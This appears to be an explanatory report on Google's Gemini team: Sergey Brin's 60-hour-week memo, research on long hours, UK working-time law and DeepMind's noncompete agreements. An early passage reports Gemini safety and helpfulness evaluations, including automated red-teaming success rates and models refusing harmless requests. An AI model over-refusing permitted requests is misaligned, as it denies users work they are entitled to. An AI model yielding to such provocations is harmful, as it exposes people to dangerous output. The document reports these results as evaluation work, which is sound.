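| Gemini 2.5 Pro | up 14.8% | down 0.9% | up 1.8% |

The 2.5 models were much more helpful than the 2.0 models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost some of the safety gain on English text. The engineers reviewed the flagged answers by hand and judged nearly all of them false alarms or not egregious. The losses were concentrated in requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes. In a separate test, Google used AI models to try to provoke dangerous answers from Gemini. They succeeded 25.2% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 26.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 38.3% with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google ran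 all of these evaluations itself, but the results look more like a correction of over-refusal, with a modest loss of safety, than a removal of guardrails.

The memo is unlikely to have caused the correction. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month later, so the model's training must have been well advanced when Brin wrote the memo. He was probably complaining about something his colleagues were already trying to fix.

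The two readings are also hard to separate in practice. If a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a certain line, raising the line lets through more harmless requests and more harmful ones. To let through only more harmless ones, the model has to get better at telling the two apart. In the tests for *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless questions. A manager who asks for fewer refusals without saying how may well get a model that answers more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones.

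Google says on its page about Gemini that it is exploring another option, adjustable filters that would let users allow a broader range of responses. Google would be trusting the users who ask for this and leaving the default unchanged.

### Reactions and replies

Some employees told The Verge it was ironic for Brin to recommend 12-hour days, since he and Page had retired in 2019, just before the AI boom, and arguably left Google without clear direction. Wilkins, in *Google Cofounder Exhorts Employees to Work 60-Hour Weeks to Create AI*, called him mostly absent since then, but by 2025 Brin had been coming in several days a week for about two years. The employees' criticism is fairer. The underinvestment in AI that Brin later admitted to began while he was still president of Alphabet, and he was now asking other people to make up the lost time. But his record has no bearing on whether 60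 hours is a good number. Critics who cited research on overwork, as AIwire did in *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025), addressed that question more directly.

Other critics objected that Brin was asking engineers to work harder on tools that might replace them. Gizmodo's *Google’s Sergey Brin Says Engineers Should Work 60-Hour Weeks in Office* compared him to a manager who asks a senior employee to train a younger, cheaper successor. Gizmodo also reported the opposing view, that cheaper software creates work for engineers because companies can build things they never had time for. The critics' objection has some force against this memo because Brin's stated goal was AI that improves itself, and he expected to need human help "initially". Gemini's researchers are better protected than most because rivals want to hire them, but Google's other programmers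 have been through several rounds of layoffs and have more reason to worry.

Brin addressed a similar question in December 2025, when Stanford's dean of engineering asked him whether students should still choose computer science. According to Stanford eCorner's transcript, he said he wouldn't avoid the subject just because AI is decent at coding, and joked that AI is probably even better at comparative literature.

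Google has said almost nothing about the memo. A spokeswoman declined to comment to the Times, and the company did not respond to Wilkins. Brin has joked about the pressure he puts on colleagues, saying at Google's developer conference in May 2025, "I think I torture people like Demis", as quoted in The Verge's *Anyone who is a computer scientist should not be retired right now*. The Straits Times reports that in June 2026 he admitted his prodding was sometimes a little disruptive. He does not appear to have publicly defended or withdrawn the 60-hour figure.

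## How long Gemini staff work and what long hours do to output

### Reported hours at Google and its rivals

About 18 months after Brin's memo, an anonymous DeepMind engineer described to Nolan working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" because there was so much to do. The engineer said that people pushed themselves hard because they felt they were in a race and had to catch up. But the engineer added that telling staff to work 60 hours all the time usually doesn't work that well, and that "people do burn out". Google replied that competition in AI was intense and cited researchers who had publicly expressed enthusiasm for the work.

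The reply is compatible with what the engineer said, since people can be excited and exhausted at once. Madhavi Sewak, a distinguished researcher at DeepMind, sounded both when speaking on the record for *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025). "Everyone is working all the time," she said, with no natural stopping point. She saw no one taking holidays or finding time for friends, hobbies or the people they love. But she was also "very excited that nerds are having our moment", and said researchers work long hours because they don't want to leave good ideas unexplored. She didn't say how many hours a week she worked herself.

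The Journal reported that top researchers and executives in Silicon Valley's biggest AI laboratories regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, but it did not break this down by company. Someone who works 100 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has less than two hours a day left for meals, travel and family. People can live like that for some weeks before a launch, but it is hard to believe that many do so all year.

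Reports from other companies also describe long weeks with longer bursts. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during pushes that lasted for weeks, according to TechSpot's summary of an August 2026 BBC report. One former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks. Meta staff described working late nights and weekends but gave no number. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta declined to comment. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has a reputation for demanding long hours, but neither the Journal nor TechSpot gives a figure for the company. Orosz (2025) reported in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm at AI startups by August 2025. The Journal's sources said that some startups had written such hours into employment contracts.

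On these accounts, 60 hours would be a fairly ordinary week at a leading laboratory. But the evidence for Google is very thin: one anonymous engineer who gave a figure and one named researcher who did not. People who talk to reporters about overwork may also not be typical of their colleagues. The Journal's only evidence that did not depend on memory was data from the expense company Ramp, which showed a surge in Saturday takeout and delivery orders on corporate cards from San Francisco-area restaurants, far above previous years. This supports the claim that people in the region work weekends, but it doesn't show how much of that work happens at Google, which runs its own cafeterias.

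The race may also lengthen the hours of Google staff who don't build models. Amin Shali, who left the company in May 2026, told the BBC that after Google shifted processors and memory storage to AI projects, other internal systems failed more often and engineers had to work through the night to repair them. Google declined to comment. In 2022, a Google engineering director predicted that AI would make a four-day week possible by 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*.

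### What munitions workers produced in 60 hours

Brin called 60 hours a week a "sweet spot" based on his own experience. Economists have measured output in weeks of different lengths, and some of the most useful data come from the First World War. In 1915 the British government set up a committee to study the health of munitions workers, who often worked 70 hours a week or more. One of its investigators, H. M. Vernon, recorded the hours and output of four groups of workers who shaped parts for shell fuzes at a large factory in the Midlands.

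Almost a century later, *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analysed Vernon's figures with modern statistics. Pencavel had 122 weekly observations, most of them on women, with average hours ranging from 24 to 72.5 a week. He fitted one curve to all four groups but let each have its own general level of output. The curve has a join at 49 hours, so the relationship between hours and output can differ on either side.

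Output was proportional to hours worked up to 49 hours. Above that, each additional hour added less than the one before. An extra hour at the 49-hour mark added about 126 of the study's units of output, and this gain shrank by about nine units with every further hour, reaching zero at around 63 hours, where total output peaked. Someone who worked 70 hours produced about as much as someone who worked 56.

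Pencavel's curve gives the following results for a typical worker, with a 48-hour week set at 100:

| Hours worked | Output per week | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100 | 100 |
| 56 | 113 | 97 |
| 60 | 115 | 92 |
| 63 | 116 | 88 |
| 70 | 112 | 77 |

Working 60 hours instead of 48 takes 25% more time and produces about 15% more output, so the 12 extra hours produce roughly as much as seven and a half ordinary ones. A worker who stops at 56 hours has already made 13 of the 15 additional units.

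These results support Brin more than his critics might expect. If he meant the week with the highest total output, 60 hours is very close to the peak, though people work most efficiently at about 49 hours. TechFinitive's *Sergey Brin wants 60-hour work weeks for AI staff*, which criticizes the memo, cites research in which output falls sharply after 55 hours. In Pencavel's estimates, the gain from each further hour falls at that point, but total output keeps rising slowly for another eight hours.

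But the 15% is uncertain. When Pencavel fitted a simpler curve to the weeks of 49 hours or more, a 1% increase in hours brought only 0.17% more output, which makes the gain from 48 to 60 hours about 6%. He also found that output rose in a nearly straight line with hours among 43 women who did the heaviest work in shell-making, even though a few worked as many as 63 hours. More than half of them worked 45 hours or less, however, so this is weak evidence about very long weeks.

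For a given number of hours, output was also about 10% lower in weeks when the factory worked on Sunday. If the same held for engineers, those who worked 60 hours over seven days would lose much of the benefit of the longer week, while those who worked six ten-hour days would keep it. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) used data on munitions workers to study neighbouring weeks, and argues that performance suffers later if a long week leaves too little time to recover. A laboratory that works 60-hour weeks for a month before a launch might therefore get most of the 15%, while one that does so for a year might get much less.

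### Shells and research

The factory could count a munitions worker's output because the worker repeated one physical operation thousands of times. A researcher's output is harder to measure, since a week might produce one good idea or none, and the idea may come away from the desk. Nobody has a reliable measure of Gemini researchers' weekly output, so Brin could not easily have checked his own estimate.

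Some of the differences suggest that researchers can usefully work longer than shell-makers. Their work is varied and less physically tiring, and many of them find it fascinating. They also spend part of their time waiting for experiments or watching training runs. Pencavel's hours exclude meals, interruptions and setup time, whereas 60 hours in an office probably include lunch and some idle conversation. Those 60 hours might be only 50 by Pencavel's count, close to the point where the munitions workers' hourly output began to fall.

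Vernon's committee found no appreciable difference in one operation between experienced workers and fairly new ones, so a factory that wanted more fuzes could hire more people instead of extending hours. Google can't do this because only a few hundred people know how to train a frontier model. If only one person understands a problem, their 55th hour on it may be worth more than a newcomer's first, even at reduced efficiency. Finishing slightly before a rival can also matter in AI, whereas finishing an individual shell slightly sooner rarely did.

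The strongest reason to expect a lower limit on productive hours in research is that a mistake can do far more damage than a spoiled shell. A tired engineer can choose a wrong setting that ruins days of computation and misleads everyone who relies on the result. Suppose that working 60 hours instead of 48 gives Google an extra 15% of an engineer's normal weekly output. If fatigue also raises the weekly chance of an error that wastes a week's work for each of ten colleagues by two percentage points, the expected loss is 20% of a week's output, which is more than the extra hours add.

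Those error figures are invented, but studies of other occupations suggest that the danger is real. Pencavel cites Rogers and colleagues (2004), who found that hospital nurses were significantly more likely to make errors on shifts of more than 12 hours and in weeks of more than 40. Nursing, like research, depends on attention and judgment, and the nurses' risk rose well before 60 hours. Pencavel also cites a study less relevant to desk work, in which Dembe and colleagues (2005) followed more than ten thousand American workers and found that those working at least 60 hours a week had a 23% higher injury rate, after allowing for other factors.

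Long hours can damage desk workers' health in other ways. According to TechFinitive, a World Health Organization study linked weeks of 55 hours or more to a one-third higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of death from heart disease, compared with a normal week. These risks are very small for young people and would still be small if they rose by a third. People who work long hours also differ from others in income, stress and habits, which makes the cause harder to isolate. The memo cited burnout and lost creativity as drawbacks of longer hours but did not mention stroke or heart disease.

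Google was pressing Gemini's engineers to use AI agents, but using AI to produce more may still mean longer hours. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed employees of an American technology company for eight months and found that those who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and worked later into the day, TechSpot reports. These employees also had to check what the AI had produced.

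### The British limit of 48 hours

US federal law sets no maximum working week for adults, but British law does, and it covers employees in Google DeepMind's London office. Under Regulation 4 of the Working Time Regulations 1998, a worker's hours, including overtime, must not average more than 48 a week unless the worker has agreed in writing to exceed the limit. Employers must take all reasonable steps to comply.

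The average normally covers 17 weeks. It is calculated as (A + B) ÷ C, where A is the hours worked in the period and C is the number of weeks. B keeps holidays, sick leave and similar absences from lowering the average. If someone takes five days off, B is the hours they work on the first five working days after the period ends.

Suppose a manager asks a researcher in London to work 60 hours a week. Over 17 weeks she would work 1,020 hours, which is over the limit of 816. She could lawfully work 60-hour weeks for a short period, though. Six weeks of 60 hours and eleven of 40 total 800 hours, an average of 47 a week, but replacing one more 40-hour week with a 60-hour week would bring the total to 820. Unless an agreement fixes the 17-week blocks in advance, the limit applies to any 17 consecutive weeks of her employment, so her employer can't avoid it by starting another run of long weeks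 as soon as one block ends.

Some of her time in the office may not count as working time. *Maximum weekly working hours*, the government's guide, counts working lunches but not breaks in which the employee does no work. If she stays from 9am to 9pm five days a week and takes an hour off for lunch each day, she works 55 hours, still well over the weekly limit. A 12-hour day is within the daily maximum, which is 13 hours according to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions.

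Google could ask DeepMind's London staff to sign an agreement opting out of the 48-hour weekly maximum. *The 48-hour weekly maximum*, from Acas, Britain's public conciliation service for workplace disputes, says this agreement should be separate from the employment contract. Opting out must be voluntary, and Google may not dismiss staff or treat them unfairly for refusing. Those who sign can cancel later with between seven days' and three months' notice, depending on the agreement's terms. It is unclear how many have signed one.

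Opt-outs from the legal limit on weekly working hours were common in British workplaces when Barnard, Deakin and Hobbs studied them for the European Commission in *Opting Out of the 48-Hour Week* (2004). They conducted 40 interviews in 2002 and found that employers preferred the opt-out to every other way around the limit because it was easy to use. They concluded that the law had done little to change a culture of long hours. They also cite government figures showing that 30% of employees in professional occupations worked more than 48 hours a week in 2001.

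The law firm DavidsonMorris warns in its *Working Time Directive Opt Out 2026 Guide* that tribunals may not regard a signed opt-out as voluntary if refusing would realistically have harmed the worker.

Google might instead argue that the researcher needs no opt-out because she controls her own time. Regulation 20 of *The Working Time Regulations 1998* exempts people whose working time, because of the nature of their work, "is not measured or predetermined" or can be set by the workers themselves. One example it gives is "managing executives or other persons with autonomous decision-taking powers". A senior researcher who decides what to study and when to come in might seem to qualify.

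The exemption is narrower than it sounds. Brightmine's *Amendment to Working Time Regulations 1998* explains that the limit covered even most managing executives, because their working time was not really unmeasured. Barnard and colleagues thought the position was especially unclear for junior professionals, who have set tasks but a lot of freedom in how they do them. It would be hard to argue that a researcher controls her own time if her contract sets her basic hours and she has to attend evening meetings with colleagues in California. If Google turned Brin's advice on hours and attendance into a rule, its argument for the exemption would be even weaker.

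From 1999, if people with some fixed hours chose to work more, the limit did not apply to the extra hours unless their employer required them. Amending regulations revoked this provision in April 2006. According to the government's guide, however, unpaid overtime still counts if the employer asks for it but not if the worker volunteers. Much might therefore depend on whether the researcher was responding to a request. A direct instruction from her manager would clearly be a request. The memo is harder to classify, because Brin gave no order but did tell staff what he considered the best working week. An employee who stayed until nine after reading it could reasonably say that he had asked her to.

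The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a government regulator, enforces the weekly limit (HSE, *The Working Time Regulations*). But someone has to raise the issue first, and a researcher who hopes to work on the next Gemini may not want to.

### Choice and pressure

Many of the people the Journal interviewed said the work had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, yet they repeatedly said they worked long hours by choice. There is no reason to think they were lying, since they are among the most employable people in the world and some are already rich enough never to work again. Curiosity is a plausible motive for people who have spent their careers on a problem and now see progress on it every few months.

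But a choice can depend on what everyone else does. Suppose ten engineers would each like to work 50 hours a week, but would rather work 60 than be the first to leave. All ten work 60 hours, although nobody forces them to. They would be happier if they all went home earlier, but none of them can make that happen alone. If they all worked 50 hours, the company would lose about a tenth of their output according to Pencavel's curve, so it has some reason not to discourage the longer hours.

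Brin encouraged this kind of pressure in his memo by describing people who did the bare minimum as demoralizing to their colleagues. His presence probably encourages it too, even when he says nothing about hours. The engineer who told Nolan about the 60-hour weeks also described Brin, with apparent approval, as "incredibly hands-on" and working hard. Seeing a cofounder at work late in the evening may inspire staff, but also make it harder for them to leave while he is still there.

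The available accounts suggest that pressure at Google DeepMind comes mainly from the AI race and from colleagues, and less from threats by managers. Conditions elsewhere sound harsher. The former OpenAI employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs, and a former Meta employee said that people moved onto AI teams had to accept or quit. Google has not published data on whether engineers who work 45 hours get the same ratings, projects and computing power as equally productive colleagues who work 60, so it is unclear how free Gemini's staff are to work shorter hours.

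Staff can also leave. Employees told Nolan that extra pay had not solved the problem of burnout. Moving to another leading laboratory may not shorten the week by much, although the former OpenAI employee now usually works 50 to 60 hours at a startup. A noncompete can also delay such a move for a researcher in London.

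## DeepMind's noncompete agreements and paid leave in Britain

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain cannot work for a competitor for up to a year after they leave, and that the company pays some of them while they wait. Its sources were four former employees, according to Storyboard18. They spoke anonymously, but Google did not deny using such terms.

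### What the former employees reported

Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that two of the four former employees said six-month noncompetes were common at DeepMind, including for individual contributors on Gemini, meaning researchers and engineers who manage nobody. Some senior researchers had year-long agreements. The length depended on seniority and role, according to TechSpot. The former employees also said that some people spent the noncompete period on extended paid garden leave. They did not say how many of DeepMind's British staff had signed such terms.

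Other publications then made slightly stronger claims. HR Grapevine wrote in *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) that Google "routinely enforces" the clauses, although an employer can include a clause in many contracts without enforcing it every time. TechSpot specified "full pay". Many headlines mentioned a year of paid leave, which was the longest term and applied to some senior people. For most of those affected, the term seems to have been closer to six months.

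Reports also differ on when the pay stops. Heise reports that DeepMind pays former employees' salaries for as long as their noncompetes last. Al-Sibai, in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*, says that only garden leave is paid, which would mean some people's salaries stop before their noncompetes end.

### De Freitas's criticism and Google's reply

The subject had become public shortly before the report, when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president of AI at Microsoft, posted about it on X on 26 March 2025. He told his former colleagues that every week one of them contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes much of the post. De Freitas called the terms an abuse of power,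 said no American corporation should have that much power, "especially in Europe", and urged people not to sign. He advised them to complain to Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, and Douglas Eck, a senior research director, both of whom he described as sympathetic.

De Freitas had a stake in the matter because his employer, Microsoft, competes with Google and was hiring DeepMind's researchers. Noncompetes made that hiring slower and more expensive. People who write to an executive at a rival company are also likely to be those who already want to leave, so the messages he received are a poor guide to what the average employee thought. But he had worked at DeepMind, and Business Insider's sources confirmed that the terms existed.

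His advice came too late for anyone who had already signed. Al-Sibai points out that DeepMind could decline to hire people who refuse to sign. A famous researcher with several offers might get the clause removed, but a new graduate probably would not.

A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's employment contracts "are in line with market standards" and that it uses noncompetes "selectively" to protect its legitimate interests. "Selectively" could mean that Google includes the clause in few contracts, or that it includes the clause in many but enforces it against few people. The former employees' account is consistent with the second meaning but difficult to reconcile with the first.

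Google's claim about market standards is plausible as far as length is concerned. Al-Sibai says that noncompetes typically last six months to a year, and that garden leave is more common in Britain than in the United States, where companies mostly reserve it for highly paid executives. TechSpot compares DeepMind's terms to those of hedge funds. These funds commonly keep departing traders and researchers out of the market for a year, sometimes longer, and usually pay their base salary but not the bonus that makes up much of their income. Their reason is similar to DeepMind's, since a trading strategy earns the most while competitors don't know about it.

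Nor is a year extreme for Europe. Heise notes that German employers may agree noncompetes of up to two years, provided they pay for them. (Whether an English court would uphold DeepMind's clauses is a separate question.)

Google's direct rivals Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all recruit in London, but none appears to have published the noncompete terms it offers staff there. Google's terms may therefore be stricter than theirs, or no different. Even if they are standard, a year away from work could set back an AI researcher more than it would someone in a slower-moving industry.

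### How the wait affects the researcher, the rival and Google

A noncompete makes a researcher less attractive to employers. Speaking to Business Insider, someone who used to work at DeepMind doubted that any company would hire a person who couldn't start for a year, and called that length of time "forever in AI". Others regretted losing chances to join startups that would not wait even a few months.

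A startup has good reason to refuse to wait a year for a new hire. If it has enough money for 18 months, it gets only six months of her work before it has to raise more. It may also change its plans or fill the post while it waits. Microsoft and Anthropic can hold a job open for a year, so the clauses probably protect Google better against small companies than against the rivals it fears most.

For the researcher, the wait reduces the value of an offer, and the size of the reduction depends on what Google pays her in the meantime. Suppose she earns £500,000 a year at DeepMind, of which £200,000 is salary and the rest is shares that vest during the year. A rival offers £800,000. If she stays for three more years, she earns £1.5 million. If she accepts the offer and has to wait a year, her income over the same three years varies as follows:

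| Terms of the move | Income over three years | Gain over staying |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | £2.4 million | £900,000 |
| One year's wait, salary and vesting continue | £2.1 million | £600,000 |
| One year's wait, salary only | £1.8 million | £300,000 |
| One year's wait, no pay | £1.6 million | £100,000 |

If she receives only her salary, a year's wait removes two-thirds of what she would gain by moving. The reports do not establish whether people who leave DeepMind keep vesting stock during the wait. Vesting would normally continue during garden leave and stop once employment ends, but a contract can provide otherwise. TechSpot's phrase "full pay" might mean only full salary. Vesting matters more to top researchers. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, reports that Google has given some of them a special class of stock options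 with an accelerated vesting schedule, so a year with or without vesting could make a very large difference.

The table leaves out changes in the rival's share price, which can matter even more. Employers often set the number of shares in a grant around the employee's start date. A £600,000 grant buys 60,000 shares at £10 each, but only 20,000 if the price rises to £30 while she waits. She then misses the growth that made the company attractive, unless the company agreed to fix the number of shares when she signed. Some people would still enjoy a paid year away, especially after a long stretch of 60-hour weeks.

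Google pays employees during the noncompete period and gets no work in return. A salary of £200,000 is a small sum for Google, but having to pay it gives the company a reason to release people from the noncompete if their knowledge has little value to a competitor. This supports Google's claim that it uses the clauses selectively. An employer has less reason to be selective when noncompetes are unpaid, because they cost it nothing.

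The clause may benefit Google more by deterring researchers from resigning than by delaying the transfer of knowledge when they do. It also weakens their position in pay negotiations, because an outside offer gives them leverage only if they might accept it. De Freitas wrote that some DeepMind staff asked him for a job because their managers had told them this was the way to get promoted. In the example above, Google would have to add £300,000 a year to match the rival's offer if the researcher could leave at once, but only £100,000 if she faced a year on salary alone.

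But noncompetes may also discourage people from joining DeepMind, since they can read the contract before they accept. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, attributed this to competition from Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research over the same period. He did not mention noncompetes, and DeepMind's share would have fallen anyway as its rivals grew. Still, the harder a laboratory has to compete for recruits, the more it risks by including a contract term they dislike.

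### A year measured in Gemini models

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, Gemini 3 in November and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Suppose a senior Gemini researcher stopped work on 25 March 2025 and could not work for a competitor for 12 months. By the time she could start a new job, her detailed knowledge of how to train Gemini 2.5 would be two flagship releases old. She would probably have seen early plans for Gemini 3 before leaving, but her new employer would have been able to test the finished model for about four months.

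A colleague with a six-month restriction could have started on 25 September 2025, about two months before Gemini 3 came out. She would still have known more about where that model was heading than was public. The 12-month term outlasts this release cycle by four months. If DeepMind wanted to keep its plans from competitors until the next model was out, it had good reason to ask for a 12-month restriction from the people who knew most.

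Some of a researcher's knowledge is still useful even after a year of leave, but she loses practice. At home she can read papers and use public models, but she can't train a frontier model without a laboratory's chips. Someone who left in March 2025 would also have missed the months in which rivals moved ahead in coding agents, and would have had to learn from colleagues what those teams had learned by building them.

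How much a researcher misses during a noncompete depends heavily on the dates. A person who was away for the six months from 1 March 2026 missed no new flagship from Google, while one who was away that autumn missed four Gemini 4 models. Counting releases is a crude measure, since these models may have a lot in common. But nobody who resigns can know whether the next six months will bring few releases or many.

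One former Google employee told Business Insider that AI felt like a space race, in which people believed that being "six months ahead or a year ahead could make all the difference". Former staff said DeepMind's noncompetes lasted the same lengths of time, six months or a year. Someone who shares that belief might think it well worth paying a salary to delay a single expert's move to a competitor by six months.

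### Whether recent leavers had to wait

John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who left for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, look like a good test of DeepMind's noncompetes. Nolan describes all three as London-based. Adler worked on AI coding and Pritzel on pretraining, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). Google was behind Anthropic in coding, and much of a laboratory's secret knowledge is about pretraining, so Google would have had few stronger reasons to use a noncompete.

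Bloomberg reported on 24 June that Adler and Pritzel planned to leave. The Next Web's account of that report gives no start date for either and mentions no waiting period, and neither company commented. Jumper said that he would take time off before starting at Anthropic, according to Search Engine Journal. He might have meant a holiday, or a period of garden leave or a noncompete.

By 10 August, Nolan was reporting that the three had recently left to join Anthropic. This could mean that they had already started work there, which would be quick for people under a six-month restriction, or that they had resigned and were waiting at home. Counted from 24 June, a six-month restriction would end on 24 December 2026 and a one-year restriction in June 2027. If Adler or Pritzel started work at Anthropic before late December, he probably had a shorter restriction or none, or Google released him early.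 None of their start dates seems to be public.

Microsoft's hires are harder to interpret. An anonymous source told CNBC that by July 2025 Microsoft had recruited about two dozen people from DeepMind in a matter of months, according to *Microsoft Poaches Google’s DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot* (Jackson, 2025). Windows Central said in the headline of *Microsoft poaches 24 AI stars from Google to supercharge Copilot* that Microsoft had done so despite DeepMind's "ironclad" noncompetes.

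But Microsoft's AI team works mostly from Mountain View and London, Fudzilla reports, and a noncompete could not have held back those who lived and worked in California. Those in London may have waited before they started. Someone who stopped work at DeepMind in December 2024 and waited six months would have arrived at Microsoft in June 2025 and could have been one of the two dozen hires. Quartz reports that Adam Sadovsky, a distinguished engineer at DeepMind, moved that June, and that Amar Subramanya, who had been a vice president of engineering on the Gemini assistant, announced in July that he had joined. Neither date shows when they stopped working for Google. Two dozen people is only about 0.4% of DeepMind's staff, which Fudzilla puts at around 6,000.

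DeepMind's noncompetes clearly haven't stopped its staff from joining rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that almost 11 people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. In Zeki's data for the year to August 2026, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind went to three direct competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. But both sets of figures cover several countries, including the United States, and they don't show how long people waited before starting their new jobs.

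Some employees leave to start companies instead. David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Nolan reports that the company is now worth $5.1 billion. Founders don't need an employer to hold a job open for them, but they still have to know whether DeepMind will consider their company a competitor. Al-Sibai reports that DeepMind's definition of a competitor is not public and suggests that confidentiality agreements are the reason.

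The best evidence that Google has enforced the clauses therefore remains the accounts of the four former employees, who described people on paid leave and lost job offers. There appear to be no reports of Google suing a departing DeepMind researcher over a noncompete. This would be surprising if researchers often defied the clauses and Google usually objected, but not if most people waited, negotiated an early release or decided not to resign. By April 2025 Google seems to have been holding some people to these terms, but the evidence doesn't show that it did so routinely or that it still does.

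### Changes since 2025

No change to the noncompetes has become public since Business Insider's report. Kavukcuoglu, one of the two leaders whom de Freitas described as sympathetic to complaints, began running the laboratory in August 2026. Employees who dislike the clauses may now have an ally in charge, though he may not be able to decide contract terms alone, and de Freitas may have overstated his sympathy.

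Google recently changed another restriction under pressure. DeepMind's British contracts contained a non-disparagement clause that banned employees from criticizing the company for life. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that employees were pressing Google to remove it. Dozens had joined an internal discussion about the clause, some comparing it to George Orwell's *1984*. A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the ban to former employees, and a spokesperson confirmed that the ban in new contracts now ends when employment does, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

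Staff were not satisfied, because the old contracts still contained the lifetime ban on criticism. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) quotes one employee as saying that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". A noncompete can discourage people in the same way. A researcher deciding whether to resign doesn't know if Google will insist on the full term, and an employer that has made her an offer may not want to take the risk. If Google removed noncompetes only from new contracts, as it did with the ban on criticism, the people who built the existing Gemini models would still have to ask to be released.

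## The law on noncompetes and the research on their effects

Whether a Gemini researcher needs Google's permission to join a competitor depends mainly on where she works. Contract terms that bar someone from working for a competitor are void by default under both English and Californian law, but only English courts make an exception when the employer shows that the restriction is reasonable. Google can therefore enforce a reasonable noncompete against a researcher in London, but not against one in Mountain View, who can join OpenAI as soon as he resigns.

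### The English restraint-of-trade test

English judges use the term "restraint of trade" for a contract that limits someone's freedom to work. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an employer can enforce a restriction on former employees only if it can show that the restriction protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable. The restriction must also go no further than that interest reasonably requires, according to Global Workplace Insider's *In its first decision on restrictive covenants in more than a century* (2019). Legitimate interests include trade secrets and relationships with customers, but not avoiding competition or keeping an employee's general skills from other companies, even if the employer paid for her to acquire them.

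In Tillman v Egon Zehnder, Mary-Caroline Tillman challenged a noncompete in her contract with Egon Zehnder, an executive search firm. She joined the firm as a consultant and by 2012 was joint global head of its financial services practice, according to Waseem (2019), in *Briefing Note Tillman v Egon Zehnder and Severance*. Her contract barred her from being "concerned or interested" in a competing business for six months after she left. When she left for a competitor in 2017, she accepted her other restrictions but argued that this one was void because "interested" would stop her from owning even a few shares in a competitor. The High Court enforced the restriction, but the Court of Appeal ruled for her. In July 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the firm, according to Employment Cases Update's report of the case.

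The justices agreed with Tillman that the clause was too wide, but they deleted the words that made it so and enforced the rest. Law Gazette's *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd* reports that a court may do this if the remaining text needs no additions or changes and the deletion makes no major difference to the overall effect of the restrictions. The argument was about shareholdings, so the judgment gives little guidance on how long a noncompete may last.

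A long noncompete is risky for the employer because a judge can delete words from it but can't replace "twelve" with "six". If a court found 12 months too long for a particular researcher, Google would normally be unable to enforce any of her noncompete, and she could start work for a competitor immediately.

### Twelve months for a Gemini researcher

If Google tried to enforce a 12-month noncompete against a senior researcher in London who helps plan Gemini's pretraining, it would argue that she knows its unpublished data recipes, its failed experiments and its plans for the next model. Her lawyers would reply that most of what makes her valuable is skill, such as sensing early that a training run is going wrong. A court would probably treat a data recipe as a secret and her judgment about training runs as her own.

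English judges have long accepted that a confidentiality clause may not be enough to protect an employer's secrets, because the employer can rarely prove that someone used a secret at a new job. In Littlewoods v Harris (1977), the Court of Appeal upheld a 12-month noncompete partly for that reason. The argument seems even stronger for AI, because if a rival's next model improves, Google can't tell from the outside whether one of its own ideas was the cause.

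Whether a 12-month noncompete is too long is a harder question. Google could argue that 12 months keeps its plans from rivals until its next model is out. But six months is reportedly common for others who work on Gemini, so Google would have to explain what the employee knows that stays valuable for twice as long. That would be easier for an employee who sees plans across the whole program than for one who works on a single part of it.

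A court judges a clause by what the parties could expect when they signed it. In Patsystems v Neilly (2012), the High Court refused to enforce a 12-month noncompete that an employee had signed in a fairly junior job, although he had since been promoted. A researcher who joined DeepMind as a new graduate and now leads a team might avoid a noncompete for the same reason, unless she has since signed new terms. A clause that names a few frontier laboratories is also much easier to defend than one that covers any company working on AI, since that would now include most of the technology industry.

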